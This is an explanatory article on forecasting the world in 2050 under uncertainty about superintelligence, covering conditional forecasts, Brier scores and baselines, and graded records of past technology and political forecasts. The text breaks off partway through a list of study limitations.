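# Reasoning about the world in 2050 when the arrival of superintelligence is uncertain

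## What does a statement about the world in 2050 claim?

Governments forecast decades ahead to plan pensions and power grids, and climate researchers do so to estimate warming. Both often choose 2050 as the target date. The standard method is to extend recent trends in population, output, energy use and health. Those trends might become unreliable guides if artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, which some researchers think could happen before 2050. Others expect this much later, or never.

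Income per head in the United States is a convenient example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, among other groups, that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists' median forecast was for US output, adjusted for inflation, to grow by 2.5% a year and reach $43.7 trillion in 2050. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects a population of 364 million in 2056, with hardly any growth in the years just before. Dividing the output by this population gives about $120,000 a head in 2050, compared with roughly $70,000 today.

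Anyone who offers that figure has judged, knowingly or not, whether and when superintelligence will arrive and what the country will be like in each case. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published claims into growth paths for the world economy, and they differ very widely. It uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 0.12 percentage points a year for AI's effect on growth, which would make world output about 3% larger by 2050. It also uses a figure of 30% growth a year or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI. If the US economy grew by 2.5% a year until 2040 and by 30% a year for the next ten years, income per head would reach about $1.3 million. The paper also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI and mainly expects growth of 5% a year until everyone dies, after which there would be no income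 to measure.

Some respondents to the institute's survey doubted that US output was a good measure, pointing out that nobody knows whether it would include economic activity in outer space, or whether the United States would still exist. The same study attributed most of the experts' disagreement to differing views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to differing views about how fast AI would progress.

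### Levels of AI, and why the threshold moves the date

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

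Many authors set these thresholds differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND Corporation, collects eight definitions. Language models drafted most of the review's prose and its authors checked it. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition, common among people who model the speed of AI progress, requires systems to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI was originally defined as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn that into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which is a far higher bar than a doubling of scientific progress.

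The choice matters a great deal for a fixed date like 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Only the first of those dates falls before 2050. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by saying that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability. That can't fully explain it, because a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, and they also note that different framings of a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

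A claim that advanced AI will arrive by a certain date can also mean different things. It may mean that a system exists inside the company that built it, that people use it widely, or that it has already changed productivity and employment. These stages can be decades apart. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The gaps may well be shorter for AI, since software spreads over existing networks and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. AI affects income per head only once it changes the economy, so a superintelligence that first ran in 2048 might barely change the 2050 figure.

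### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The $120,000 figure can appear in three kinds of statement that look alike on the page.

- Forecast: "There is a 50% chance that US income per head will exceed $120,000 in 2050."
- Projection: "If output grows by 2.5% a year and the population reaches 364 million, US income per head will be about $120,000 in 2050."
- Scenario: "During the 2030s AI systems take over most office work, while hospitals and courts admit them slowly and an ageing population holds back the labour force. By 2050 US income per head is about $120,000."

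A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability. A projection is a calculation of what follows if its assumptions hold. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, and it need not have a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance that income in 2050 will be below $120,000, and it turns out to be $90,000. That counts only slightly against the forecast, because the forecaster considered a figure below $120,000 as likely as not. A projection's arithmetic would still be correct, and the outcome would show only that growth or population differed from its assumptions. To fault a scenario, which doesn't predict the outcome, a critic has to show that its parts don't fit together or that no plausible path leads there.

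Climate science distinguishes between forecasts, projections and scenarios. The California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* defines a climate forecast as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve, and a projection as the simulated response to an assumed path of emissions. In the *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, a scenario must be plausible and internally consistent, and is neither a prediction nor a forecast.

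The population figure in the income example is itself a projection. The Congressional Budget Office, which supplies the US Congress with budget estimates, assumed that the laws of 30 September 2025 would stay in place, that fertility would fall from 1.58 births per woman in 2026 to 1.53 in 2036, and that net immigration would average 1.2 million people a year from 2037. The office cut its population projection for 2055 by 2.1% within a year of its January 2025 edition. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) gives a somewhat higher average of 369.9 million for 2047 to 2056. These differences have little effect on the answer, because a 2% error in population changes income per head by about 2%, while one extra percentage point of annual growth raises it by about a quarter.

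### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The economists' 2.5% is an unconditional forecast, so it already averages over every course they thought AI might take. A conditional forecast is about what would follow if some other event happened. The economists also made one of these, for "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. The median economist forecast that growth would then be 3.5% a year and that output would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, or about $150,000 per person. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

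The economists' $150,000 figure is not an estimate for a world with superintelligence. The rapid case is defined by AI doing "many tasks" in 2030, which is well short of "virtually all", and it leaves open what AI does in the following twenty years. Even within that case, the economists were very unsure. They gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. If growth held at those rates from now until 2050, income per head would reach about $84,000 at the low end or $337,000 at the high end.

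A conditional forecast can also include changes that the supposed event doesn't cause. In the rapid case, the economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, but they attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Treating the whole fall as AI's effect would overstate that effect by about a factor of two.

A forecaster's conditional and unconditional forecasts must be consistent. If a forecaster divides the future into mutually exclusive branches, such as "superintelligence by 2050" and "no superintelligence by 2050", the unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each branch. Two people can therefore agree on what every branch looks like and still give different figures for 2050, because they assign the branches different probabilities. Sarma and colleagues see a practical reason to ask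 for the conditional forecasts separately. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance, and a forecast that assumes the policy would at least address that question.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to prove wrong, because a person who gave an event a 70% chance may have judged well even if it didn't happen. It takes many forecasts to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and the truth falls inside their 80% ranges about 80% of the time.

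The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its common form, it is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose Ana and Ben each give a chance of rain for Monday and for Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday.

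| | Monday (rain) | Tuesday (dry) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80%: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 30%: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | 0.065 |
| Ben | 95%: (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | 60%: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 0.181 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ben's forecast for Monday was bolder than Ana's and he was right, but he gained less than 0.04 over her. He lost 0.27 on Tuesday, when he was wrong, because squaring penalizes large errors heavily. The rule also gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

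Calibration alone is a low standard. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days and 15% on the other 80. It rains on 18 of the 20 days and 12 of the 80, so she is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is better, at 0.12, because she can tell wet days from dry ones.

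There is no such run of days for the arrival of superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, since nobody can yet compare stated probabilities with what happened. *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter from the US National Academies, proposes judging a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This standard is attractive for 2050 because people will make those decisions decades before anyone could score the forecasts. But the chapter concedes that judging a decision also takes hindsight, so people would still have to wait to find out whether a forecast succeeded.

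### The baseline

The forecaster who said "30%" every morning was only repeating the town's average. Such a rule is a useful benchmark because anyone can apply it without skill or effort. An expert whose errors are as large as the rule's has added nothing to it. The colleague scored 0.12 against the rule's 0.21, so she removed about 43% of its error.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models, which predicted 3,068 effects of economic interventions from 39 papers. It compared them with two crude benchmarks, one that always predicted no effect and one that predicted the average effect found in other papers. The models did substantially better than both, and their stated ranges contained the true effect about as often as they should have. Without the benchmarks, readers could not tell whether the models' errors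 were small because the models had some insight or because the effects were easy to predict.

The baseline for 2050 is the future in which the trends of recent decades continue. It relies on extrapolation, which in the National Academies' account treats the future as a logical extension of the past and becomes less reliable if the forces behind the trend change. Official baselines differ slightly because they also assume that the law stays the same. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that current laws on spending and revenue generally stay in place, and it describes the result as a benchmark for measuring the effects of proposed legislation, not a prediction. In its latest 30-year projection, as the Peter G. Peterson Foundation summarises it, US output grows by an average of 1.7% a year, which works out at about $100,000 per person in 2050.

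The economists' forecast was more optimistic. The institute's working paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares their 2.5% with typical baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Their $120,000 forecast will be closer than the $100,000 baseline only if income in 2050 is above roughly $110,000.

The baseline differs from the branch in which superintelligence never arrives, since that branch could still contain a great deal of useful AI, or a major war, and could end up well above or below the trend. People who warn of rare breaks in the trend will also usually score worse than the baseline, even when their probabilities are right. Suppose a break by 2050 has a 20% chance, and one forecaster says 20% while another follows the baseline and says 0%. If the trend continues, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.04 and 0. If it breaks,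 they are 0.64 and 1. The first forecaster has the better expected score, 0.16 compared with 0.20, but with only one 2050 to check against, there is an 80% chance that the first forecaster gets the worse score.

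## How accurate have technology forecasts twenty or more years ahead been?

Researchers have graded several collections of technology forecasts for dates that have now passed, such as 2000 and 2020. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) evaluates 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, considered very likely by the end of the century. Fye and colleagues (2013) graded technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applies the same method to forecasts at least ten years ahead on a wider range of subjects. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked Army scientists to grade predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. *Have Past Foresight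 exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reviews the largest collection, which comes from surveys that the Japanese government has run since 1971.

| Grading | Forecasts | Judges | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | 8 experts from industry and universities | Average mark of 2 or better on a five-point scale | About 45% |
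| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Analysts at a consultancy | Event within 30% of the horizon either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | Analysts at the same consultancy | The same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | 10 US Army scientists | Marks from 0 to 1 for a tested or working system | Average of 0.76 |
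| Yokoo | Topics from five surveys, 1971–1992 | 12 expert panels | Fully or partly realised, whatever the predicted date | About 70% |

The results range from 14% to 76%, and a good deal of that spread comes from the graders' rules.

### What counts as a correct forecast

Some forecasts are easy to grade. Albright's judges gave some of their best marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and to satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. But they agreed much less about vague predictions, such as Kahn and Wiener's "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, checked Albright's work in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) and found the method reasonable enough that he saw little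 point in grading the list again.

In a later review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser collected both precise and vague forecasts. In 1980, forecasters predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which can be checked against the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. In 1964, forecasters expected that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", but didn't specify how often a forecast has to be right to count as reliable. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it could beat people at chess.

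Even when a forecast is precise, the grader has to decide how much error to allow. In 1972, forecasters expected carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, so a strict grader would mark them wrong. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction, which is a little over eight years for this 28-year forecast. The level reached 380 in about 2005, so the forecast was correct by that rule.

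This margin grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast has to come within three years, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. That may be why Mullins found no loss of accuracy at longer horizons: 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, compared with 36% of those more than twenty years ahead. Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep drop, to 14%. Kott and Perconti note that the team removed forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so the 14% describes horizons of about 11 to 20 years, although people often cite it against long-range forecasting. Mullins's documents may also have been better than average, since Open Philanthropy chose them partly for their analytical rigour.

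Many of the failures in Mullins's sample were failures of timing. Of the 423 events in the timing analysis, 236 happened at some point, but only 152 happened within the margin. The average error ranged from about five years for forecasts from models to ten years for those from expert judgement. Mullins concluded that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, but that comparison covers only events that happened. The other 187 include predictions whose dates had passed without the event, so leaving them out excludes the most optimistic errors. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a formal count, reaches the more familiar conclusion that futurists judge fairly well what will become feasible but often expect it too soon.

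Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 comes from a much more generous test. They took 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Judges gave a statement full marks if, by 2020, a system in any country had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use. They could also give part marks, and they deducted nothing if a technology arrived long before the predicted date. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess. But they also made the test harder by deleting the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", and by pooling opposing predictions about laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, which could not all come true.

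They give an even higher figure, 89%, for statements that pointed towards areas where research had advanced and was still active. This test is too easy to be very useful, because a forecast of commercial fusion power could have passed it in most decades since the 1950s.

### The Japanese Delphi surveys

About every five years, the Japanese government asks experts how technology will develop over the next thirty years. It uses the Delphi method, in which organisers give a group the same questionnaire at least twice and show everyone a summary of the answers before each new round. Some experts move towards the majority, and the median answer becomes the forecast. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questions made opinions converge, especially about dates.

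Experts can converge on a wrong date. Those in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would arrive in 2015. Shortly afterwards, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo sees this as a typical weakness of the method, because a median can hide a minority who expect a breakthrough. The predicted year in which doctors would be able to stop cancer from spreading has moved later with each survey. In the ninth, experts expected a suitable drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

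The ninth Delphi survey's panels judged that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys had come about at least in part. They did not compare predicted and actual years, because the actual year was often hard to determine. Most of the 70% had come about only in part. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) reports in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) that twenty years after the first survey, 28% of that survey's topics had come about in full and 36% in part. Twenty years after the fifth, the figures were 10% and 58%.

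Japanese experts did not necessarily become worse at forecasting. Topics that the experts expected soon made up 24% of the first survey but 2% of the fifth. The later surveys also had more questions about how widely people would use a technology, which the panels found hard to grade and often marked as partly realised. The choice of which topics to grade may also have raised the first survey's success rate. According to *The 5th Technology Forecast* from NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, the first grading covered 530 of the 644 topics. It apparently included topics with later predicted dates only if they had already been realised.

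Expert polls do far worse when the predicted dates must also be right. Mullins's sample included an early Delphi study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964, and fewer than one in five of that study's graded forecasts succeeded. Some of the forecasts were strange. For example, the experts predicted that armies would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. Mullins's analysts suspected that they themselves had misunderstood such forecasts.

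The Japanese surveys are still running. In the eleventh, experts answered questions about 702 topics in the period up to 2050, according to NISTEP. If the earlier pattern holds, most of those topics will be realized in some form by then, but far fewer will match the original description or arrive on time.

### Why computing did better

Forecasts about information technology did better than those about other fields in several of the gradings. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. In narrower categories, sensing scored 0.95 and weapons aimed at visible targets scored 0.50. In the Japanese surveys, a high share of information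 technology topics were fully realised, while transport and energy did poorly.

Albright's explanation is that the trends were already visible in 1967. Computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and a forecaster could ask what people would do with them if that continued. Cheaper equipment also let more people experiment, and some of their results made the next generation of equipment cheaper still. Hibernation had no comparable record of steady improvement. Kott and Perconti are more cautious and call the reasons "far from obvious".

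Forecasts were probably also more likely to come true when they described a service rather than the equipment that would provide it. In the first Japanese survey, experts predicted a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels by 1980. Any network that took bookings would satisfy this forecast, so the experts didn't have to foresee the internet. In 1992 they predicted that ISDN, a digital telephone standard, would connect almost every country by 2004. The panel marked that forecast unrealised because another technology had taken ISDN's place, although people still wanted to send data around the world.

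Physical technologies can fail for more reasons. According to Yokoo, cost, along with technical problems, was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. In medicine, the panels blamed technical difficulty for more than three-quarters of the failures. For example, the fifth survey's experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. They also expected disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste by 2009, but social opposition delayed it.

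The evidence doesn't support applying Albright's 80% to forecasts about superintelligence, even though superintelligence would also be an information technology. Kahn and Wiener's successful computing forecasts were mostly about wider uses of existing machines, and their advantage came from visible trends in cost and capability. A forecast of a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task has the same advantage only if some measured trend points toward such a machine.

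### Why the record teaches so little

Muehlhauser looked for studies of this kind and commissioned Mullins's, then concluded in his review for Open Philanthropy that it was hard to learn much of value from past exercises. One reason was vague wording, and another was that even clear forecasts can be impossible to check decades later. For example, a 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available statistics counted people aged 15 and over. Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could check only 435 of them.

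Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving a number. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases.

Muehlhauser considers two readings of this. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true, or they may have meant only that most items had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". He takes this to mean chances between 17% and 83%. The 100 innovations on the main list should then have had chances above 83%. About 45% came true, so on this reading Kahn and Wiener were severely overconfident.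 Giving every item a 92% chance would have produced a Brier score of about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

Hit rates also need a baseline. Old forecasts seldom come with one, but Parente and Anderson-Parente's study of mental health care, described by Kott and Perconti, allows a simple one. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would occur within thirty years and that the other nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. A person tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

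Dated forecasts are harder to compare with chance. Mullins calculated that someone guessing dates at random would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method beat this. Trend analysis, models and scenarios clearly did, at 31% to 49%, but expert judgement succeeded only 17% of the time in the sample used for the test. Mullins tested only whether a method did significantly worse than 21%, so passing the test does not mean that a method did better. The 21% also assumes that the guesser spreads events evenly over 59 years, and Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing.

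Most forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known exercises usually had no plan for checking their forecasts, and few had forecasters compete on the same questions. *The Year 2000* made Kahn the leading figure in a new field decades before anyone could check his list of forecasts.

All this makes it hard to know what good forecasters did differently. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded, compared with only 16% of those from expert judgement. But the subject, the date or the forecasters' skill could explain this gap as well as the method could, because almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer, while the trend forecasts came from three documents on space technology, agriculture and the growth of cities. Mullins also tried to predict accuracy from combinations of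 method, subject, horizon and origin, but found no model that met the study's standard.

The gradings also leave out technologies missing from the forecasts. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps their study's most serious limitation. They consider missing a technology as serious as predicting one that never comes, because a country that fails to foresee an enemy's new weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. A list of forecasts about 2050 could likewise score well and still omit the most important development.

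Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting avoid many of these problems, but most of their published results concern much shorter horizons.

### The dispute over individual futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common objection was that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. To test this, he asked the research group Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that they were famous for entertaining stories, so choosing them should not favour people who happened to predict well.

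Arb gathered about a third of their non-fiction and graded hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks. The figures below cover predictions at least thirty years ahead. The last column counts ambiguous cases and near misses as failures.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, ignoring ambiguous cases | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
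| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's successes include his 1964 prediction that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and another that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Heinlein's record was much weaker. He predicted in one place that medicine would have conquered the common cold and in another that people would still be looking for a cure. Arb could mark 17 of his difficult predictions right or wrong, and only one was right. Karnofsky calls the group's record mediocre at worst and far from hopeless.

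Arb's grades involved a lot of judgement. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also had to estimate how surprising each prediction would have seemed at the time. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model apply much the same marking scheme to one of Asimov's articles. The model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions they had in common. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that another judge could get noticeably different percentages.

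The writer Dan Luu reaches a much harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, wrote too vaguely to be scored. Luu considers all of their records poor.

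Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of forecasters. Karnofsky assessed three novelists who made predictions on the side, while Luu assessed people known as futurists, whose bold predictions may well have helped make them famous. Luu also looked for people with better records and gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%, which the essay counts as a success and which is close to Clarke's 47%. So the two critics may not disagree about how good a given hit rate is. Luu admits to choosing the better forecasters from memory, which could easily favour those who turned out to be right.

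Kurzweil's record is the clearest example of how much measured accuracy depends on who grades the predictions. He claims 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind an article that repeated the claim and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two further gradings, of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Among the predictions for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by nearly three to one, and 52% were flatly false. These figures are probably the fairest, because other people graded the predictions and the dates were fixed in advance. They suggest that Kurzweil was right about half the time at ten years and about a quarter of the time at twenty.

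Luu attributes Kurzweil's errors to his habit of assuming that growth will accelerate and then rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that human lifespan was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year annually. According to Luu, life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide rise came mostly from poorer countries catching up. The forecasters Luu rates highly knew their subjects in detail and learned from earlier mistakes.

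Karnofsky and Luu also use the record to answer different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether serious people can say anything useful about the distant future, and a hit rate near 50% on surprising predictions is enough for him. He treats overconfidence as a separate fault, so he can accept that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident and still think their list showed some insight. Luu wants to know which current predictions to believe, and a mixed record helps little with that unless it is clear which methods produced the successes. The forum post *Dan Luu: futurist prediction methods and accuracy* says Luu takes the poor record as evidence against current attempts to predict the long-run future.

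Karnofsky argues that today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than the novelists' remarks did, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, surveyed experts and practised stating probabilities. Practice with probabilities may well reduce overconfidence, but it is less clear that the extra hours make forecasts more accurate. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of professional work at the Hudson Institute, and about 45% of the innovations they predicted arrived on time. Asimov and Clarke, mostly writing off the cuff, scored 44% and 47% respectively. The three sets of predictions may have differed in difficulty, and nobody has measured by how much.

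## Can people give reliable probabilities for events decades away?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has been asking political experts for numerical probabilities since the mid-1980s and checking them against events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of its kind. Very few of the forecasts it scored looked more than five years ahead, though people often cite it as proof that experts can't see further than that.

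### What *Expert Political Judgment* measured

Tetlock analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that, on a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time.

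Some questions looked as far as 25 years ahead, but most of those were still unresolved in 2005. Muehlhauser reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that the book's "long-term" results usually covered three to five years, with a few ten-year forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which is probably the source of the popular claim.

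The experts' forecasts were not very good at one year and only slightly worse at five. Open Philanthropy reprints the scores in its notes to Muehlhauser's review. The gap between the experts' probabilities and the actual frequencies averaged about 15 percentage points for questions one or two years ahead and 16 for the longer ones. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over the short periods and 13% over the longer ones.

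Tetlock's later tournaments, which the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, identified "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of the tournament questions closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did clearly better, and about as well as they did four months before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but the data stop at about a year.

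### Forecasts of bombs and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked two small groups, one in 1988 and the other in 1997, for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one verifiable test. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 nuclear specialists, assessed a similar list. They also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation, and nine of them specialized in such disputes. The rest were highly educated people from other fields, whom the study calls generalists.

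Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, because nobody could name the US president 25 years ahead. They also left out countries like Iceland, which anyone could have ruled out as a nuclear power. India, Pakistan and North Korea later declared and tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea counted twice because they were on both lists, so the answer after 25 years was "yes" for five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%). Nine of the 40 borders changed (23%).

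The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" column shows the score for always giving a probability of zero. The last column shows the score for giving every case the true average percentage, which nobody could have known at the time.

| | Specialists | Generalists | "No change" | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
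| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Both groups became less accurate as the horizon grew, but they still beat both benchmarks at 25 years. The nuclear specialists did so by a wide margin. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists. On borders, the generalists did slightly better, giving 41% to the changes that happened, compared with 37% from the specialists. Both groups gave 14% to the changes that didn't happen.

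A second measure covers only how well forecasters ranked the cases. It is roughly the chance that a country that went nuclear got a higher probability than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, reports that the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

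Political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, argued that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that outsiders already know them. The spread of nuclear weapons fits this description, because a country needs particular materials and engineering, and leaders who want the bomb enough to accept sanctions. Border changes fit it less well, because they happen for many local reasons and few people are experts on secession in both Nigeria and Canada.

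Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggested that the generalists had relied too heavily on a simple theory that any capable state with dangerous neighbours will want a bomb. The forecasts mostly fit her suggestion, though they don't show directly what the forecasters were thinking. The generalists gave Saudi Arabia 14% and Iraq 49%, while the specialists gave them 6% and 37%. But the specialists gave Iran 52%, slightly more than the generalists did, and Iran did not test a weapon.

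Tetlock and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of their study:

- The samples were small, and the questions were an afterthought in a larger project.
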